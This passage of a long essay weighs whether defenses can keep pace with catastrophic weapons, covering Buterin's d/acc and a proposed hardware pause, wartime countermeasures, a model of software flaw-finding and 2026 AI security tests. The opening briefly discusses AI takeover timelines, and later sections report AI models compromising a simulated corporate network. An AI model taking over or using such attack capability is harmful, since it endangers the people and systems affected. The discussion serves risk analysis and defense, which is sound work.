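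Kokotajlo expects power to be too concentrated by then for this to work. The second-best AI might be six months behind, which he thinks is probably too far, and it might not be on humanity's side either. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag would matter less, because an AI takeover and building new infrastructure would each take years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, doubts that people would build the defenses in advance, since even Covid did not bring massive investment in fast defenses.

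Buterin's own complaints support Yudkowsky on this point. He told Wiblin that governments had neglected clean indoor air since the pandemic, although nearly everyone agreed in theory that it was important. His argument gives good reason to think people could use advanced AI to build such defenses quickly, but much less reason to expect them to do so.

### A standby power to pause AI

In the sequel, Buterin accepts that building defenses may not be enough if dangerous AI is only about five years away. He would first try liability, which would make people pay for the harm their AI does. If something stronger were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. He thinks a year of emergency work could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

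One version would put a secure chip in all industrial-scale AI hardware but exempt laptops and other consumer hardware. The industrial hardware would stop working unless it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's machines and leave another's running. Buterin considers this important because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety rules.

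This is a form of global control. It would require a worldwide agreement, inspections and a few institutions with the power to halt an industry. It would move the world a step away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition by providing a reliable way to solve one global coordination problem. But it would be far less intrusive than a freedom tag, because nobody would watch individuals and those institutions could not use the mechanism to punish a particular person, company or country.

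A drawback of requiring all three signatures is that any one of the bodies could stop the machines by refusing to sign. If each had a 1 percent chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, such as to extract a political concession, the chance that at least one did so would be about 3 percent per year and 26 percent over a decade. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent a single body from stopping the machines, but two would then have to agree before the world could pause.

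Buterin himself warned Wiblin in 2024 that if the world built the infrastructure for a pause, people would try to seize it for other ends and use it to block all kinds of technology. He kept his design narrow in scope to prevent this, and he expects the nuisance of weekly signatures to discourage anyone from extending it to consumer devices. But he also expects that whatever runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The controls would then stop working unless they were extended to laptops, which he wants to avoid.

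By July 2025, he favored a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for militaries, as probably the least intrusive way to slow dangerous AI. Such a treaty is conceivable because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialized chips. The same approach would not work for Bostrom's easy bomb, which needs only glass, metal and a battery.

### Who would pay?

Defense is often a public good, which makes it hard to fund. A clean-air system, for example, also protects people in the building who didn't pay for it. Decentralization makes funding even harder, because a company that gives away its designs and keeps no control over its users has fewer ways to earn money.

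Buterin has worked on several ways to fund public goods. In quadratic funding, which Gitcoin uses, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, including $9,900 from a shared pool, while a single $100 donation gets nothing from the pool. The formula rewards wide support, which someone can fake with 100 accounts. Buterin designed a version that limits the payment for each pair of accounts, which caps how much an attacker can take. In deep funding, a newer method, jurors compare the value of two projects at a time, and AI models extend their judgments to thousands of other projects.

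All of these methods decide how to divide money, but somebody still has to provide it. Liability could bring in private money. Buterin suggests, for example, that the owners of equipment should be liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. The threat of liability is weaker for the worst disasters, though, because no company could pay for the deaths of a billion people and the courts might not survive.

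Much of the money so far has come from a windfall Buterin received in 2021, a huge quantity of the joke cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. He gave a large part of it to a Covid relief group in India, expecting the group to raise $25 million at most, but it raised about $470 million. More than half went to Covid relief and medical infrastructure in India. Another part went to Balvi, an organization that funds work on vaccines, air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light and early detection of epidemics, and requires that work to be open source.

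In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, began a program for companies that build defensive technology, with the option to invest $250,000 in each. *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024) concluded a one-day summit on d/acc at Devcon, an Ethereum conference.

In January 2026 Buterin set aside 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, to fund open-source projects over the next several years. The news report *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws $45M In ETH To Fund Open-Source Infrastructure Projects* lists secure hardware, privacy software and biotechnology among the aims. It names Vensa, which develops open computer chips, as one recipient. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, describes the goal as a complete set of hardware and software that people can verify for themselves. In May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed "sanctuary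 technology", meaning systems that provide safety without taking away freedom.

These sums are small for the task. Buterin told Wiblin that many useful defenses against disease would need perhaps $5 billion of government money, and his $45 million is less than 1 percent of that.

Funding would not ensure that people refrain from building dangerous things. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* points out that d/acc relies on a culture in which developers build only technologies that meet its standards and win approval for doing so. That culture would have to last for generations, despite strong incentives to abandon it. Buterin has seen a milder form of this problem in Ethereum. He says that when he recommends a goal, people change perhaps 10 percent of what they do and relabel the rest as work toward it.

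### Domains where attack stays ahead

For black balls, the most important objection is that some attacks may have no good defense. Wiblin raised this with Buterin, citing an argument from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai expects AI to speed up research in every direction, and argues that a lasting advantage for attack in even one of them could be enough to destroy civilization.

Buterin replied that strong defense in one domain can make up for weak defense in another. Cannons made castles far less useful, he said, but it is unclear whether warfare as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago. He thinks the most advanced technology may turn out to be reasonably good for defense, though the transition could be dangerous.

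This kind of compensation works only if the stronger defense blocks some step of the attack. Secure computers could stop a terrorist from stealing the design of a virus, but they would do nothing once the virus was spreading. They would also be no help against a homemade nuclear bomb. Buterin classes nuclear weapons as favoring attack. Resilient food and power supplies would help the survivors of a nuclear attack but wouldn't save the cities that were hit.

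Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of differential technological development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Bostrom also endorses differential development, as a partial measure. Where protective technology falls short, Bostrom turns to policing and global governance. Buterin has no general answer for those cases beyond his proposals for AI hardware, but he told Wiblin that he was open to slowing down specific fields if defense proved insufficient.

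## When did defenses neutralize new weapons in the past?

Military history gives some reason to hope that defense can catch up. Between 1915 and 1944, defenders found countermeasures to several weapons that had seemed nearly unstoppable. The weapons still killed people, but they no longer threatened to decide a war. The table shows how long each countermeasure took and what defenders lost in the meantime.

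| Weapon | Main attacks began | Delay before an effective defense | Losses in between | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas | April 1915 | Weeks for a crude mask, over a year for a good one | More than 1,000 dead in the first attack, thousands more by 1916 | Device, plus drill |
| Magnetic mine | September 1939 | About six months | About 80 ships by the end of 1939, to mines of every kind | Mostly a device |
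| U-boats in packs | Second half of 1940 | Nearly three years | More than 2,000 merchant ships | Both |
| Bombers over Britain | Summer 1940 | None by day, no full answer by night | More than 40,000 civilians, mostly at night | Both |
| V-1 flying bomb | June 1944 | About ten weeks | More than 5,000 dead | Both |

### Gas and magnetic mines

On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French trenches. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, reports that the gas killed more than 1,000 people and wounded about 4,000 within minutes. An international declaration of 1899 had banned projectiles that spread poisonous gas, but its wording did not cover cylinders.

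The attack opened a gap more than four miles wide, but the German command had regarded it as an experiment and had no reserves ready to exploit it. Germany released gas several more times over the next month, but by then the defenders had primitive masks. According to *Chemical Warfare in World War 1* (Heller, 1984), the Germans got no more than a few hundred yards beyond their first advance.

The first gas masks worked because chlorine was simple to neutralize. Once the Allies had identified the gas, they could protect soldiers with a cotton pad soaked in thiosulfate. By July 1915, British soldiers had a treated hood with a window, and in 1916 they got the small box respirator, which had a filter that chemists could adapt to new gases. Soldiers also had to learn to put a mask on quickly and keep it on. When a British medical officer questioned 384 gas casualties in March 1918, nearly 15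 percent admitted they had worn no mask during the bombardment, and 44 percent had taken theirs off at times.

Those men were victims of mustard gas, which undid much of this progress after Germany introduced it in July 1917. It burned the skin as well as the lungs, and according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, it could injure soldiers who touched it days after an attack. When it was first used, British troops felt no immediate effects and left their masks off. British gas casualties, which had been falling, rose sharply. The Allies found no complete protection before the war ended, although mustard gas killed only a few percent of the people it injured. By Fitzgerald's figures, gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the war but only about 90,000 deaths, roughly 1 percent of the war's dead.

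The magnetic mine was harder to figure out, because at first nobody in Britain could examine one. An ordinary mine of the time floated on a cable, which minesweepers could cut, and exploded when a ship struck it. The German magnetic mine lay on the seabed and exploded when a steel hull passing above disturbed the magnetic field. Trench Art's *How Britain Beat Germany's Magnetic Sea Mines* calls Germany's head start nearly disastrous for Britain. *Fighting the Secret Weapons* describes a large group of ships anchored near Shoeburyness, at the mouth of the Thames, unable to sail until someone cleared the channel.

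In late November 1939, a German seaplane dropped a mine on mudflats, and the falling tide exposed it. Lieutenant Commander John Ouvry and his team disarmed it. According to the Australian War Memorial, the physicist Albert Wood and two assistants then took its fuze apart at Portsmouth.

Once the British knew how the fuze worked, they could defeat it in two ways. They fitted ships with a coil of cable and ran a current through it to produce a magnetic field that canceled the ship's own, a method called degaussing. They also towed long electric cables that set off mines at a safe distance. Both methods were in wide use by the spring of 1940. The work went quickly partly because Britain had been developing magnetic mines itself, and The Engineer's *November 1945* reports that earlier British studies of ships' magnetism had prepared the way for degaussing. Later in 1940, Germany responded with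 mines that reacted to the sound of a ship, and the British had to develop new defenses.

### Submarines, bombers and flying bombs

Defeating the U-boats, Germany's submarines, took more than one device. Britain had sent merchant ships in escorted convoys since the start of the war. After Germany conquered France in 1940, U-boats could sail from Atlantic ports. They began attacking convoys in packs at night, on the surface, where British sonar could not detect them. In 1942 alone, U-boats sank more than 1,100 merchant ships.

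Larger convoys were part of the solution. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues at the Admiralty found that in 1941 and 1942, convoys averaging 32 ships had lost 2.5 percent of their ships, while convoys averaging 54 had lost 1.1 percent. Escorts guard a convoy's perimeter, which grows more slowly than the number of ships inside. Doubling the number of ships in a circular convoy makes its perimeter about 41 percent longer. The Allies could therefore protect more ships with the same escorts by sailing them in larger groups.

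The other part was airborne radar. U-boats carried receivers that could detect the first radar sets but not the new 10-centimeter sets that British aircraft began using against them in early 1943. Long-range aircraft also closed the gap in mid-Atlantic where convoys had sailed without air cover, and codebreakers helped locate the packs. U-boats sank more than 100 ships in March 1943. In May the Allies sank about 40 U-boats, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes. Britain could wait nearly three years for this turnaround partly because it could replace lost ships, increasingly with ones from American shipyards.

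Defenders had more warning about bombers. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". This was a reasonable view at the time, because fighters needed many minutes to climb to a bomber's height, and without early warning the bombers would have left before the fighters reached them. British planners later feared that bombing could kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a war.

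In February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that an aircraft reflected enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect it. By the outbreak of war, Britain had a chain of radar stations along its coast. Germany also had good radar, but Britain had built an organization to act on what its stations detected. The stations telephoned their sightings to a central room, where staff compared the reports and removed duplicates. Controllers then directed fighters to the bombers by radio, so the fighters could wait on the ground until they were needed. Between July and October 1940, the German air force lost about 1,700 aircraft and gave up its large daylight raids.

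Most bombers got through on any given day, but the defense worked because the attackers had to keep making raids. If defenders shoot down 5 percent of the bombers on each raid, only 36 percent of the crews survive 20 raids. The same logic applied to U-boats, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who needs to succeed only once or doesn't expect to return.

The success was narrow because the coastal radar could not guide a fighter close enough for its pilot to see a bomber in the dark. The night raids known as the Blitz had killed more than 40,000 civilians by May 1941. Radar small enough to fit in a night fighter was starting to help by then, but the raids ended mainly because Germany moved its bombers east to invade the Soviet Union.

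The V-1 was a small, pilotless jet aircraft with a large warhead. The first ones hit London on June 13, 1944. Each flew only once, so shooting down a few percent would have achieved very little. At the start of the Blitz, anti-aircraft guns had fired an estimated 20,000 rounds for each aircraft they brought down, because a shell had to hit its target or explode at exactly the right moment.

The proximity fuze, a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell, detonated the shell near its target and removed most of the guesswork from timing the explosion. Radar and mechanical computers aimed the guns, and the V-1 flying bomb was easier to hit because it flew straight at a steady speed. In mid-July, commanders moved the guns from the outskirts of London to the coast, where they had a clear field of fire and shells that missed would fall into the sea. The guns shot down 17 percent of their targets in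 the first week after the move and 74 percent by the end of August. On August 28, only four of more than 90 V-1s reached London.

The defense relied on work that began well before those ten weeks. Work on the fuze had begun in 1940, for use against ordinary aircraft. British intelligence had reported the weapon in 1943, and commanders had drawn up a defense plan by early 1944.

### Rockets and cannon

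Less than two weeks after that success, on September 8, 1944, the first V-2 rockets hit London. The V-2 came down faster than sound, so people heard it only after it exploded, and no gun or fighter could stop it. V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain. Before the attacks began, Britain had obtained the wreckage of a V-2 that crashed in Sweden, but understanding the rocket did not help Britain intercept it. The attacks stopped in March 1945 because Allied armies overran the launching areas. London survived without a defense because each rocket carried only about a ton of explosive and Germany could build only a few thousand.

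Missile defense has improved greatly since then, but ballistic missiles still get through in large numbers. Over nearly three months in the fall of 2026, Ukraine shot down 26 Russian ballistic and hypersonic missiles. Outside researchers estimated that Russia had launched 331, which would mean Ukraine intercepted about 8 percent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Much of the problem was supply. The American Patriot system can stop such missiles, but Ukraine had far too few interceptors, and the United States was delaying deliveries.

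Cannon made castle walls vulnerable, and defense took generations to recover. In 1449 and 1450, French armies with good siege guns retook dozens of English strongholds in Normandy in about a year. High stone walls were easy to hit and shattered under cannon fire. Engineers eventually built low, thick walls backed with earth, with angled bastions from which defenders could fire along every face. Fortresses of this kind spread through Italy in the 1520s and 1530s, some 80 years after the Normandy campaign.

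These fortifications were also ruinously expensive. They had been an effective defense for decades when the republic of Siena began building a large set in the 1550s, but Siena could not pay for enough of them. It spent so much that it could not afford an army or a fleet to relieve the city when its enemies besieged it, and Siena surrendered in 1555.

### Drones over Ukraine

The same contest has moved much faster in the war in Ukraine. Since 2022, Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, cheap long-range drones that carry explosives and crash into their targets. Ukraine's most important recent defense is another cheap drone that chases and destroys them, which it began using on a large scale in 2026. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the overall interception rate had been 80.2 percent in December 2025.

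Russia then introduced faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), which blames Ukraine's leaders for not anticipating the change. Ukraine's defenses have been catching up since September.

| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | No figure |
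| October | 66% | 89% |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |
| Early December | At least 80% | 95 to 100% |

The September and December figures come from *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026), the October figures from *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026), and the November figures from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). All originate with Ukraine's government or military, which has an interest in reporting success. If they are roughly right, the share of jet drones getting through fell from 45 percent to 20 percent in about three months.

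The drones that get through still do a lot of damage. Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October, and Ukraine failed to destroy about 1,600 of them. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) counts at least 372 civilians killed that month, 177 of them by long-range missiles and drones. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation". A country can keep fighting despite losses like these, but it could not if each drone carried a weapon that destroyed a city.

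### What the successes had in common

In every successful case, the defenders survived the first attacks. Chlorine gas broke four miles of a front hundreds of miles long. Early versions of a weapon are also often weak. In October 1914, Germany fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops, who never noticed the irritant. In January 1915, it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians in weather so cold that the chemical did not vaporize.

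Such delays would cause far more deaths with Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb. If 8,000 attackers each killed a million people, spread evenly over ten years, a defense that took six months, as with the magnetic mine, would arrive after 400 million deaths. Deaths would reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion after 18 months, so a defense that took as long as the one against U-boats would come much too late.

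Defenders also learned from weapons they captured or recovered. The mine at Shoeburyness is the clearest example, and the British also studied captured U-boats. But a sample helps only if the weapon has a weakness, as the V-2 wreckage showed. By contrast, the defense against bombers came from a general discovery about radio waves and didn't require a captured aircraft.

All these defenses depended on a state that could mobilize scientists, factories and soldiers. By July 1918, the American chemical warfare program had more than 1,900 scientists and technicians, making it the largest government research program in American history to that point. The Allies used about 22,000 people to protect the port of Antwerp from V-1s in the last winter of World War II. Such efforts require a working government and economy, which a black ball might destroy first. Central governments also ran nearly all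 of these programs, whereas Buterin wants decentralized defense. Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones come closer to what he wants, although an army still has to coordinate them.

Finally, each weapon belonged to one government or a small group of governments, with limited factories and known territory. The Allies ended the V-weapon attacks on Britain partly by capturing the launch sites. Thousands of unconnected people with a homemade weapon would have no common launch site to capture and no commander who could call off the attacks. The historical successes are therefore better evidence about Type-2a vulnerabilities, where the attackers are states, than about Type-1, where they could be anyone.

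### Only survivors write the history

A more basic problem is that if a weapon had wiped out humanity, no one would be left to study how defenses failed. Anyone who looks back will therefore find that humanity survived every earlier weapon, whether the risk was low or people were lucky.

This selection effect is strongest for extinction. Bostrom's threshold is much lower, and a weapon that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave many survivors to record it. No such weapon appears in the historical record, which is evidence that they have been rare so far, though future technologies may be different.

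A milder form of the same bias affects the choice of cases. Most of the successes above are British, and Britain was surrounded by sea and had years to prepare. The Netherlands faced the same bombers but had no time to develop a defense. On May 14, 1940, German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam, and the Dutch command decided to surrender the same day. The atomic bomb is missing from the list for a similar reason. Japan announced its surrender nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and no country has since found a way to protect its cities from a large nuclear attack.

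Even an unbiased record would be too short to offer much reassurance. Suppose defenders had found defenses against 20 dangerous weapons in a row. If each new weapon had a 14 percent chance of being impossible to defend against, a run that long would still happen about one time in 20, so it could not rule out a risk that high for the next weapon at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Optimists can reply that people now respond to new threats much better than they used to. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin pointed out that scientists produced powerful Covid vaccines within a year, using technology that had matured only in the previous decade. In 1918, no country could have made a vaccine against the influenza virus, which nobody had yet identified. One large drug company now employs more researchers than the American chemical warfare program did.

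This is a good reason to expect faster defenses against some threats, especially diseases. It is less convincing for weapons in general, because attackers have gained from the same progress. Ukraine needed about six months to stop 80 percent of the jet drones, roughly as long as Britain took to deal with the magnetic mine in 1940. A faster response also can't help much against a weapon that does most of its damage on first use. For such weapons, the better precedent is Britain's daytime air defense, which was working before the main attack came because people had spent five years building it.

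## What decides whether defense keeps pace with attack?

Researchers measure the offense-defense balance in ways that can give opposite answers. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann) defines it as a ratio of costs, like the 3:1 figure mentioned earlier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists other meanings the term can have in discussions of computer networks: how tempted each side is to strike, how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, how far a small country can threaten a large one, and how much trouble defense causes ordinary people, such as having to remember thirty passwords.

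These measures often give different results. Scholars of cyber conflict tend to think attackers have the advantage, and hacking has cost companies a great deal of money. Yet its military effects have mostly been small and reversible, and it played a limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estimates of the cost of attacking differ by a factor of a million. Lohn collected nine arguments that favor attackers and nine that favor defenders, and concluded that no single answer covers how AI will change the balance. Lohn thinks it is more useful to ask whether a particular change helps attackers or defenders.

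Against a black ball, even a very favorable cost ratio is not enough if a single attacker can pay the price and kill billions.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that a fixed ratio implies that an attacker can always offset a doubling of the defender's spending by doubling its own. This is wrong for a border wall. A wall that covers half the border is of little use, because the attacker can go around it, as Germany went around France's Maginot Line in 1940. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful.

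They built a similar model for software. It concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, the defender finds and fixes D of them, and they search independently. The chance that the defender missed any given flaw is (N − D)/N, so the number of flaws the attacker can expect to use is:

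usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Chance the defender missed a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | Impossible |

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so better search tools give the attacker more to use. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, the defender's repairs remove usable flaws faster than the attacker finds them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. The same tool can therefore help attackers when it is new and defenders once it is good enough. But the defender has to fix nearly all the flaws, because someone who has fixed 90 of 100 can still expect to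 lose to an attacker who finds only ten.

They describe conditions that are enough to produce this pattern. A fully defended point must hold, and the defender must be able to defend every point with enough investment. Until every point is defended, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point and do real harm if it succeeds at even one.

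Missile defense probably does not meet these conditions. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting. Then 9 percent of the missiles get through, so about one missile in an attack of ten hits the ship. If both sides had a hundred times as many, about 90 missiles would hit, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles had not changed. To prevent this, the defender would have to fill the sky with interceptors so densely that no path was left open, and the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover and attack several targets in turn, but this is far from certain.

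The difference is that a repaired flaw stays repaired, while shooting down one missile does nothing to stop the next.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but real software changes constantly. If developers add 20 flaws every month and defenders fix half of those present, the program settles at 40 flaws before each month's repairs and 20 after them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) notes that even a repair can introduce a flaw. Defenders therefore need to find flaws faster than developers create them.

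The assumption that the two sides search independently may be too pessimistic. If both used the same tool and it always found the same 50 flaws, the defender's repairs would leave the attacker with no usable flaws, rather than 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts do, which would favor the defender. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that in human searches, attackers would rarely have found the flaws that defenders fix, so the fixes did little good. The model gives the same result at low effort. If a program has 10,000 flaws and the defender fixes 100, the repairs eliminate only 1 percent of what the attacker finds.

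The model also assumes that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. In practice, the remaining flaws are likely to be the hardest to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the basic pattern still holds, but that this added difficulty could delay the point at which defenders benefit.

The most important simplification may be treating every flaw the defender finds as fixed. If each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws but the defender has repaired only 30, the attacker can use 63 flaws, compared with nine if the defender had repaired all 90.

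### Features that favor each side

The model leaves out much of what matters in a real conflict. Several features help defenders:

- The target has a finite number of weaknesses, and defenders can find them all.
- A repair costs nothing to copy, so one team's work can protect everyone.
- Defenders designed the thing under attack and can rebuild it. They can also watch what happens inside it.
- An attack takes time, which gives defenders a chance to notice and react.

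Other features help attackers:

- The weapon copies itself, so one release can reach people the attacker never chose.
- Defenders must build, ship and install something physical in every place they want to protect.
- One success is enough.
- Attackers choose the target and the moment, while defenders have to keep everything running and get approval for changes.

Lohn's lists include both the argument that attackers need only one success and the argument that they must get through every layer of defense. Both can be true. If a network has five layers and an attacker has an even chance of passing each, the chance of getting through all five is about 3 percent. But if the attacker tries 100 such networks, the chance of breaking into at least one is 96 percent. Layers therefore protect a particular target much better than they protect a large population of targets. How much this matters depends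 on whether a breach of one network harms only its owner or everyone.

### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

Software is the best current test of the theory, because AI has quickly made both sides much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on CyberGym, an academic test, language models went from finding under 20 percent of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. If these were shares of all the flaws in a program, software would, under the theory, be past the point where attackers gain most. Out of 100 flaws, the attacker could use 16 when both sides found 20, and about 13 when both found 85. But a test with known answers doesn't measure how many flaws remain in real programs, and the calculation assumes defenders fix everything they find.

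The number of known flaws has grown. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counts 93,450 new entries in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities by November 9. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the total passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

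The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, which would be about 1,400 flaws. Most newly found flaws have not led to attacks, but if the total doubled and the share stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws doubled too.

Repairs have been slower than discoveries. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its strongest models so that they can find flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's analysis of the results up to November 2:

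| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Reported as found | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Between early September and early November, the project added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. People are the bottleneck both before and after a flaw is reported. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software then have to check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

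The ledger somewhat overstates the gap. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading, and points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442.

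Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in the same two months. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. If so, searches overlap much more than the simple model assumes. This overlap helps defenders who repair quickly, but it also makes an unrepaired flaw unlikely to stay secret.

### Proving that a program has no flaw

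Formal verification uses a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, to rule out an entire kind of flaw, so defenders don't have to search for each flaw of that kind. Until recently it was too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years of expert work.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In some cases, Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof.

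This is the closest defenders come to complete coverage in any field, and an attacker with more computing power cannot overcome a correct proof. But each proof covers only the property and conditions it states. One shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. It does not protect against a stolen password, and 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software.

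### An attack that became cheap

In November 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well AI models could attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its staff had spent five months building. The network followed many best practices for defense and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

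The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. The first model to do so succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

The test left out some of the defenders' main advantages. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the institute had switched off the public version's safeguards. A real company might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. Still, the results show that careful design alone no longer keeps a capable attacker out.

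Safeguards also delay attackers only for a limited time, because companies release other models whose weights anyone can download and run without safeguards. The institute treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In its 2025 tests, the lag was 6 to 10 months. By 2026, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, it had fallen to about four months. With a four-month lag, open models would match GPT-6.2 Astra by about March 2027, though the institute warns that its measurement does not predict how soon they will catch up with the latest jumps in capability.

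### Organizations that patch slowly

Four months is more than enough time for a company that installs updates every week. Murphy and Stone argue that most companies are instead "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

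This neglect used to be fairly rational. Skilled hackers were scarce and chose the targets that paid best, so a small firm could expect to be left alone. AI changes this by making attacks cheaper. Suppose that breaking into a small firm would bring a criminal $2,000 on average. An attack that takes $10,000 of expert labor would lose money, but one that costs $168 would be profitable, and so would attacks on thousands of similar firms.

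At the other extreme, large technology companies can sometimes remove a flaw before anyone depends on it. Google used AI to find a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the bug was fixed before the public release, so no user had to install a patch. Defense has an advantage when it comes this early. The scaling model describes large technology companies reasonably well because they invest more as the threat grows, but it describes trailing-edge organizations badly because many of them increase their spending only after an attack.

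Learning from attacks is an expensive way for companies to improve security, but most survive it, so society has been able to tolerate slow and uneven defense against hacking. That defense might not be enough against a cyberattack that could disable power or water across a continent. Lohn notes that attacks on computers could in principle cause disasters in almost every other field.

### How far the lesson carries beyond software

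Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and terrorism to future work. The features that help software defenders are much weaker there.

| Feature | Software | Engineered virus | Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders remove the weakness? | Yes, by rewriting the program | Partly, through immunity or clean air | No, except by moving people apart |
| Does the repair copy at no cost? | Yes, though people must install it | The design does, but doses and filters do not | No |
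| Is there time to react? | Often hours or days | Perhaps, if someone detects the outbreak early | None after the explosion |
| Does the weapon copy itself? | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Could one success devastate civilization? | Probably not | Possibly | No, but thousands could |

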